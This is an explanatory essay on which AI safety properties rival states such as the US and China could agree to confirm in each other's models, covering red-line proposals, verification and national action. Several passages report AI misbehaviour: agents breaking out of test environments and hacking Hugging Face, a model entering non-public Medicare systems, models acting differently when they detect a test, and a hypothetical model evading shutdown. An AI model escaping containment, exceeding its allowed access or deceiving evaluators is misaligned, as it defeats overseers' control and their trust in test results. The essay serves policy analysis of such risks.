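# AI safety properties that rival states share an interest in confirming

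## What it means to confirm a safety property in a rival's AI

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and a failure on either side could seriously harm the other. An AI system that escaped its developer's control in one country could spread to computers in the other within hours. A terrorist group that used an American or Chinese model to engineer a disease would endanger both populations. Researchers and diplomats have therefore asked whether rival states could agree on some safety properties that each wants the other's AI to have, and then check that it has them.

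A safety property is a true-or-false statement about an AI model, its operator or its facilities that bears on catastrophic harm. "This model cannot walk a novice through making a nerve agent" qualifies, but "This model is trustworthy" does not, because nobody has said what would make it false. The usual candidates concern keeping a system within set bounds, being able to switch it off, preventing it from copying or improving itself without permission, and denying help to non-state groups that want weapons of mass destruction. Confirming such a property means obtaining evidence good enough to act on without having to trust the other state, and most of the difficulty is in doing without that trust.

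### Models, weights and the buildings they run in

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on numbers called weights. Engineers start with more or less random weights and have computers adjust them many billions of times until the outputs improve, rather than writing the model's rules by hand. The resulting weights fit on a handful of storage drives, and anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run the model, including someone who stole them. An inspector who examines the weights learns rather little, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do by reading so many numbers.

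An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or online accounts. Someone gives it a task, and it takes a step, looks at the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours without a person watching. An agent can do harm directly, while a model that only answers questions can do harm through the people who read its answers.

Large models are trained and run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the power supply and cooling they need. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide, but the model weights stored in them are easy to hide and can be sent elsewhere over a cable.

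The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that most of the leading American models are closed, while China is pushing for wide adoption of cheaper, open ones.

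Because of that split, American testers can confirm more than Chinese testers can. They can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it for as long as they like, without asking Beijing. Chinese testers who want to examine a closed American model can at best send it questions, and ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. Openness lets a rival measure what the published model can do, but it makes it impossible to confirm that the model stays in one place or that its developer could switch off every copy. It also reveals nothing about any models the same company runs privately.

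### Four things a property can be about

Some properties concern how a model behaves in given circumstances, such as whether it stops work when its operator orders it to. Testers check this by giving the order many times in many settings. However many settings they try, they are still inferring from a sample, and a model may act differently when its surroundings look like a test.

Other safety properties concern capability, meaning what a model could do if someone tried hard to draw it out. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens may still be able to give useful answers once someone trains the refusal away, so its behaviour doesn't establish what it can do. To establish that a capability is absent, testers have to try at least as hard to elicit it as a determined attacker would, and persuade others that they did.

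A property can also be about a facility, such as whether the data centre is connected to the outside internet, how many chips it holds, and whether it has a breaker that cuts their power. Inspectors can look at such things, count them and photograph them without knowing much about AI.

Other safety properties concern the conduct of the operator, the company or ministry in charge, such as whether it lets agents start new training runs without a person's approval or lets junior staff copy the weights. The evidence is mostly logs, written procedures and employee testimony, and the operator produces nearly all of it.

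The same fear can lead negotiators to ask for different kinds of safety property. If they fear an AI system that nobody can stop, they might ask that the model not resist a shutdown order, that the building have a working breaker, or that someone with authority to pull the breaker be on duty at all hours. Any one of these can hold while the others fail. Two governments that agreed only to "stoppable AI" might therefore have agreed to different things without noticing.

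### Confirming, trusting and testing at home

States trust each other's word more often than their rhetoric suggests, usually when a lie would have consequences for the liar and do limited harm to the victim. Trust requires few resources, but it is a poor basis for decisions about catastrophe, and confirmation is meant to replace it.

A company is much better placed to test its own model than a foreign government is. It has the weights, the training records and the engineers, it can repeat a test next week, and it doesn't have to rely on a rival's honesty. Suppose Chinese officials invite American experts to examine a model. The visitors need to know that it is the model China really uses, not a safer one kept for inspections, that the computer running the test reports the true results, and that no second data centre is running a version they never saw. The hosts worry that access deep enough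 to settle those questions might also let the visitors learn how the model works, or steal it.

Some arithmetic shows what this difference in position does to the evidence. Say that American officials put the chance that a Chinese developer keeps a certain model off the open internet at 70%. They hold an inspection, which a compliant developer would pass 95% of the time. Suppose first that a cheating developer would pass 95% of the time too, because it chooses which machine room to show. A pass then leaves the officials at 70%, exactly where they began. If a cheat would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lifts them to about 96%:

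(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

The figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. A passed test is weaker evidence the more often a violator would also pass it. A developer's own safety report can therefore be careful and honest but still worth little to a rival government, which cannot tell it from the report a dishonest developer would have written.

How much evidence a state needs depends on what it plans to do with it. Confidence of 96% might be enough to continue talks, but it would be weak grounds for giving up a defence that the state could not quickly rebuild. An inspection that often accuses compliant developers would also soon wreck the agreement it supports.

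### The three tests

A safety property must meet three conditions before rival states can base an agreement on it. First, each state must gain when its rival's AI has the property. Properties that meet this condition are called common-interest properties. Second, the property must be worded precisely enough that engineers from two hostile governments, given the same facts, could agree on whether a violation had occurred. Third, each state must be able to get evidence that its rival's AI has the property without requiring the rival to reveal more secrets than it would accept.

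Suppose two households share a wall. Each benefits if the other never leaves a pan of hot oil unattended on the stove, because a fire would destroy both houses. The interest is shared and the rule is precise, but neither family can check that the other follows it, because neither can see into the other's kitchen. They can agree to keep smoke alarms and let each other test them once a month. The tests confirm that the alarms work, but not that anyone is watching the pan, so a family with a working alarm could still start a fire.

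Proposals for AI agreements routinely replace the property people care about with a related one that somebody can check. This is often the right choice, but the substitute addresses only part of the original concern, and it is worth asking in each case how large that part is.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments began to discuss the confirmation of AI safety properties seriously in 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep models from non-state actors. That protocol comes closest, among the year's official ideas, to a property both states would want to confirm, since neither government gains when a terrorist group obtains a powerful model.

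The mood was poor before the American and Chinese leaders' next summit, in Washington in September. ABC News reported American accusations of "aggressive, malicious" Chinese efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Chinese accusations that Washington wanted a monopoly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and for cooperation with China to achieve it, but also for continued limits on China's chip purchases. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, and that it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

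US and Chinese negotiators held talks in the days before the summit between Trump and Xi, and Bessent used them to press for a way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at the close of the summit the governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

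The United States and China use different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the forum is called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Chinese officials kept calling it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be mere branding, but any agreement with obligations would have to define which systems it covers, which is harder than agreeing on a name.

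The Chinese readout of the summit also included a substantive statement, quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*: "AI must be kept under human control." Of the three tests, the statement does well on shared interest, because it is hard to think of a government that would gain from a rival's AI running out of control. It fails on precision because it doesn't specify which AI systems it covers or what control means. Control could mean that a model obeys orders, that a building has an off switch, or that a company requires people to sign off on important decisions. Checkability can't be assessed until someone has picked a meaning.

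The incident channel has a similar gap. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. That had not changed by mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

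OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Australia's Medicare system. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If a similar event involved a Chinese or American agency, officials in the two countries could today disagree in good faith about whether it called for notifying the other government.

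Even with clear thresholds, a warning channel would serve a different purpose from confirmation. It carries reports only after something has gone wrong, and only if the operator has noticed the problem and is candid about it. A lack of warnings would therefore be weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### The November meeting and the British plan

It is not entirely clear whether the promised November exchange happened. On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning declined to say when the dialogue would first meet or who would attend, and referred the question to the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, a month later, Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He also expected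 the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary of the plan did not list those topics.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit and amid what Ng called fresh friction over American chip restrictions (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to keep it always under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent afterwards announced an understanding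 that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December, no public report of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared, and neither government had published any result on model testing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

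In the same interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. He evidently sees no conflict between keeping that lead and talking about safety, and the two can be compatible. But a government that considers its lead a safety measure will closely examine any inspection that might narrow that lead.

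Britain has proposed a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. China might prefer another venue. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* reported in September 2026 that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, though the ministry also said it was ready to keep talking with Washington.

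The British list at least includes checks, but the Compact is so far only one government's aim for next year. An independent check could also be just an audit by a firm in the developer's own country. In that case, the United States and China would each have to decide whether to believe the other's auditors.

None of these agreements and plans gives one state a way to verify whether another is keeping its word. Lonergan points this out about the September deal, which also has no enforcement mechanism and would not restrain either country's AI development. She suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step like those Washington and Moscow took during the Cold War to make their actions less opaque to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. By that standard it is a reasonable start. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation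 could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Neither the deal nor such exchanges would let one government confirm anything about the other's models.

There are four main views on what states should do next. Supporters of red lines, including many AI scientists, want governments to start with a short list of prohibitions that would bind every state. Advocates of national action reply that each country can make its own AI safe through its own laws and security measures, and should not wait for a rival's consent. Supporters of deterrence expect a state to avoid reckless projects when it knows that its rivals could sabotage them or retaliate. Others want rules on chips and data centres, because inspectors can count machines far more easily than they can judge a model.

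## The case for a short list of shared prohibitions

Supporters of red lines point out that an escaped AI system or an engineered disease would spread across borders. Even a government trying to win the AI race therefore has a selfish reason to want certain things never to happen in its rival's laboratories, whether or not it trusts the rival or agrees with it about censorship, chips or Taiwan. Because the list is short, each side gives up little by accepting it and can keep competing over everything else.

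The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 petition to governments, describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Its best example is the 2024 agreement between the US and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. This was about the easiest case available, since neither government had shown any wish to hand over its launch authority. The agreement also gave neither side a way to check the other's promise.

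### Five red lines from Beijing

Scientists were writing such lists before the petition. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading Chinese and Western researchers, and the participants in Beijing in March 2024 issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a roster on the website of the research group FAR.AI. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They and their colleagues proposed five red lines:

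| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line limits | Words left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | An ability | "improve", "similar or greater abilities" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | An act | "unduly", "influence" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | An outcome | "substantially", "actors" |
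| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An ability, defined by its outcome | "autonomously", "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | An ability, defined by its outcome | "consistently" |

An inspector can search an agent's logs for a forbidden act more easily than they can rule out an ability. An outcome depends on the model's users as well as the model.

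Take replication. A good coding agent can already write software, rent servers and move files, so on one reading it crosses the line the day its developer finishes training it. On another reading, an agent on a computer with no network connection isn't able to copy itself anywhere, and the line is really about the computer. (What counts as copying, and what counts as self-improvement, are separate disputes.)

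The word "unduly" in the prohibition on power-seeking implies that an AI system may acceptably gain some power, but the signatories did not settle who decides how much. For example, a company might tell an agent to win customers and buy more computing time, and the agent would gain influence and resources by following those instructions.

The word "substantially" in the weapons prohibition needs a baseline, since help that is trivial to a trained virologist might be decisive for a novice. The word "actors" is a bigger problem for rival states because it includes governments. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, and neither is likely to accept a rule that keeps AI out of its own weapons laboratories. They share an interest in denying such help to terrorists, but a rule limited to that would be narrower than the one the scientists wrote.

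The line on cyberattacks came too late to keep models from gaining the ability to carry them out, though it could still work as a ban on letting agents attack anyone. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, as cited in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One can argue about whether the losses were "serious", but it is hard to maintain that leading models lack the ability.

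Deception may be the most important of the five, because a model that fools its testers can make the tests for the other four unreliable. Prohibiting models that "consistently" deceive still permits a model that deceives rarely, and a single deception during an inspection might be enough to invalidate the results. This is already a practical problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 but could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its real behaviour, because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

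The Beijing signatories called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and asked for methods to make the lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. They also put the burden on developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would stay within the lines.

### Venice, Shanghai and China's own framework

Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) described how that proof might work. Developers would show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as Beijing's. Early-warning thresholds would mark the levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing one. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to write a safety case, a quantitative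 argument strong enough to convince the scientific community, and independent auditors would examine it.

This could lead to numerical definitions of the vague terms. But the developer would present its evidence in its own country, so the Venice signatories also asked for research into ways for states to verify each other's claims, using outside auditors, software audit trails or mechanisms built into AI chips. They described such verification as something for the future.

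In July 2025, top Chinese and foreign scientists signed another statement in Shanghai calling for red lines, along with research on AI that is safe by design. *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about that month's World AI Conference, reports two warnings from people closer to power. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank spoke about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, spoke about losing control of AI that improves itself. A foreign government trying to judge whether Beijing shares these fears would probably learn more from these warnings than from another statement signed by scientists.

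China's official guidance covers subjects fairly similar to those on the Beijing list. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised as version 2.0 in September 2025, lists the loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. But the framework is only guidance, and it sets out risks and precautions rather than prohibitions like the scientists'.

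### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call, which opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The Chinese signatories include Yao, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The American signatories include the Nobel laureates John Hopfield and Jennifer Doudna, and staff of the leading companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. None of the signatories could commit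 the Chinese or American government.

Signing also committed signatories to little, because the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. One of its example red lines is a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control of them. Z.ai could easily sign the petition, but it could hardly accept that ban without changing how it releases models, because it publishes their weights and cannot switch off other people's copies.

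The organisers divide red lines into those on uses, meaning what people may do with AI, and those on behaviours, which they describe as what AI systems "can do". Their examples of forbidden uses include handing nuclear launch authority to AI, mass surveillance, and passing off a chatbot as a human. Their examples of behaviours resemble the Beijing list, but where the scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself, the campaign would prohibit developing and deploying systems that can do so without authorisation. This difference is useful because the campaign's wording applies to developers, and a government can punish a company for releasing a model.

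Lawmakers have so far found it easier to ban uses of AI than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of jurisdictions that matter in AI but host no leading developer. Their prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Most properties that rival states would want to confirm in each other's AI concern capability or control, and there is much less law on these to copy.

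The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would produce a clear and verifiable list in July. A General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would then allow treaty talks to begin by December. In late September they were still asking governments to start negotiating. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and other groups put first a demand for a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They complained that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits.

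More than 27 heads of state and government have signed a call for AI to remain under human control. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) gave an earlier count of what seems to be the same coalition, and noted that the United States and China were missing.

Both were missing again in November, when France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, called the declaration weak.

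The American government objects to the whole approach. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council the same week against letting dialogue drift toward global governance. The campaign counts Vice President JD Vance, along with China's premier, Li Qiang, among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, though including Vance is a generous reading of the administration's position.

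The Global Call has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss its deadline, but UN officials are still pursuing the idea on a longer timetable. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In late November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He wants it to include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

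### What makes a red line workable

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by a group that included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposes three criteria for behavioural red lines. They are clarity (the behaviour is well defined and measurable), obvious unacceptability (any violation would be a severe harm that society plainly rejects) and universality (the line applies in the same way everywhere and at all times). The paper adds that compliance should require engineering well beyond a filter on the model's output.

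Their bans on self-replication and on breaking into computer systems meet these standards fairly well. They concede that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. This is a problem for rival states, since keeping such weapons from terrorists is probably their clearest shared aim.

The criterion of clarity is close to the precision that an agreement between rivals needs. Obvious unacceptability is a weaker condition than shared interest, because governments can all condemn breaking into computers while their intelligence services do it every day. The group also did not require that a foreign government be able to check compliance, so a red line could meet all of the group's criteria and still leave each rival relying on the other's assurances.

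In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed these problems for an afternoon at the Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes ideas that gathered notable support there, though not full consensus. The short list quickly grew to cover seven areas, including children's safety, critical infrastructure and the use of AI in courts. As the list grows, it looks less like the minimum that all states could accept.

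On loss of control, the participants discussed an outright ban on models that update their own weights in real time. Some pointed out that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They thought any universal line in this area would first require coordination between the United States and China, and they expected governments to claim exemptions for national security. For weapons, several preferred to extend the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear arms to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. Many warned that red lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic.

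The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their six workshops. This is only modest evidence that rivals agree, because the same campaign convened all six workshops and the governments it names as taking part do not include the United States or China.

The Singapore Consensus more plausibly includes both sides of the rivalry. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, up from 11 countries the year before, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Some contributors work for Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and others for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The Consensus argues that competitors can share some safety research with little disadvantage to themselves,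 much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Its first example of such an "area of mutual interest" is carefully defined risk thresholds.

All of them contributed as individuals, however, and to a research agenda, not a policy. One item on that agenda is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control, so researchers from both countries agree that they need such lines and that nobody has yet defined them well enough to use. Casper and Mindermann also state that current tests cannot generally rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

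### Agreement in words

The main objection to red lines is that two governments may sign the same sentence because each reads it differently. Suppose both accept that AI must not substantially help anyone build a biological weapon. American officials might take this as a promise that China will stop publishing the weights of its most capable models, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Chinese officials might think it gives them the right to test closed American models. The dispute would break out after the signing, and each side would accuse the other of bad faith.

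Dong Ting of Tsinghua University gives a Chinese version of this worry in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that American institutions largely write the standards by which American companies count as safe, and that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy. Dong expects continued disputes over where to draw red lines and where test data comes from. Chinese scientists signed the Venice statement, which relies on safety cases and thresholds, so the dispute is over who defines these terms rather than whether to use them.

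Supporters reply that arms treaties also began with principles. The Global Call's organisers cite the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Dong similarly argues that Cold War rivals could agree to arms control without trusting each other, because they could verify compliance through satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections.

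The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from holding germs in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, a standard about as vague as "unduly". The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. Half a century after it began, the treaty still has no inspectors, whereas the chemical weapons treaty came with lists of substances and a body to check them. An agreement can survive a vague start, but it may never become more precise.

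Much therefore depends on whether signing a principle speeds up the work of defining it or reduces the pressure to define it. The record since 2024 supports the sceptics. The Beijing signatories asked for operational red lines in March 2024, and many of the same people were still listing them as a research priority in July 2026, by which time models had become far more capable. Dong would first have scientists from both countries decide which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how outsiders could check it without seeing the weights. That order seems more promising, though both governments would have to be willing to let their scientists try. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees on which capabilities to prohibit.

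## The case for national action or deterrence instead of mutual checks

Each government has reasons to keep AI under its operators' control and away from terrorists, whatever its rival does. Some analysts therefore think that Washington and Beijing can make AI much safer without confirming anything about each other's models. Others want the United States to get so far ahead in AI that China has to accept limits. Still others expect each country to hold back its most dangerous projects for fear that the other would sabotage them.

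### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that the two countries can currently agree on binding limits, and expects the important decisions to come from within each country. Each would test its models and restrain their use because it thinks its own security requires this, even if the other did nothing.

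Talks would help each country do this better. American researchers have more experience testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. Chinese regulators have spent four years running a mandatory registration and testing system. Sharing such methods is risky because a rival can also use a test for a new ability to learn how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a method would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to use it.

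He also insists that the talks must not become a bargain, and that the United States should walk away if China offers more safety in return for looser controls on American chips. He argues that AI safety takes sustained effort from people who want to solve the problem, which a half-hearted concession won't produce. This seems right about research but is less convincing about simple measures such as keeping a data centre off the internet, which work just as well when the operator resents them.

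MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a similar proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they keep models inside safe environments and how they test for a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would not negotiate, and they would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models or China's preference for open weights.

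MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons as a precedent for national action. In their view, the statement reflected two separate decisions, since neither country's policy depended on the other's. Diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce them. This reading is plausible, but it makes the statement a poor guide to cases in which a country would have to give up something important to show restraint.

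A Chinese proposal, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), goes somewhat further. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University would start with misuse by non-state groups. She suggests that the two governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint working group would discuss pre-release testing, and designated officials on each side would take calls in an emergency. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Sheehan might regard that as a small bargain, though Xiao presents it as a way to keep technical talks from collapsing.

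If the parallel view is right, both states will adopt the safety properties that protect their own people without imposing much of a burden. They will test whether models can help with biological weapons and restrict what AI agents can do in banking systems and power grids, though probably at different times and under different rules. They will do less about harm that falls mostly on foreigners. For instance, China benefits when its companies gain customers around the world by publishing model weights, while other countries suffer much of the harm if criminals misuse those weights.

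Events in 2026 give this view some support. In April, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model could discover unknown software vulnerabilities, and chose not to release it publicly. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, and the American government briefly restricted foreign access to it. In July the government was still limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. No agreement with China required any of this. However, keeping Mythos from foreigners also kept it from China, so the government didn't have to choose between safety and its lead over China.

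Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* found in July that neither country had a clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier models. The American process was voluntary and incomplete, and in China many ministries and agencies could claim responsibility for the subject. If self-interest is enough to make each government act without mutual checks, each should soon give a body the authority to hold back a dangerous release. Several more years without such a body, while officials keep calling the risks grave, would be strong evidence that self-interest is not enough.

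### What a conversation can reveal

Sheehan doesn't want Americans to take Chinese assurances on trust. He argues that a long technical discussion often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. This is sensible, because it is hard to fool experts for several hours about whether you know how to test a model. But a government that understood a risk and had decided to run it could send equally good experts. The discussion is therefore much better evidence that a state could put a safeguard in place than that it has done so.

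Such evidence would still be useful, because without any information, each government may assume the other is ignoring safety altogether and feel foolish for being careful itself.

The American and Chinese governments' meeting in Geneva in May 2024 is not an encouraging precedent, though analysts disagree about why. The Americans sent technical experts, and the Chinese sent diplomats and political officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch, which better planning could avoid. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues that the difference revealed what Beijing wanted. He says the Chinese side used the meeting to complain about export controls.

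The present talks have not clearly separated AI from trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced a new dialogue was under way. Discussing AI within trade consultations makes it easier for officials to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, though they need not do so.

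Some Americans also value the talks for reasons that may put off the Chinese side. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, said that dialogue lets the United States see China's successes and failures. Without it, she said, Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese engineer who read this might reasonably say little about a failed safeguard.

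### When safety costs the lead

Sheehan's example of a technique worth sharing made the model safer and slightly more capable. It is harder to say what a government would do about a safeguard that delayed its models.

In May, a Commerce Department analysis put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. If an American company found that its new model sometimes evaded shutdown and that a reliable fix would take five months, the United States could wait for the fix and still be about three months ahead. A second five-month delay would put it behind. A Chinese company that waited five months to fix the same problem would end up about thirteen months behind instead of eight.

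A purely selfish government might still accept the delay, since an AI system that nobody can stop would endanger its own citizens first. But if it expects its rival to release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, waiting would give up its lead and still leave its citizens exposed. For this reason, RAND, an American research organisation, has described the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental tasks, as a possible prisoner's dilemma.

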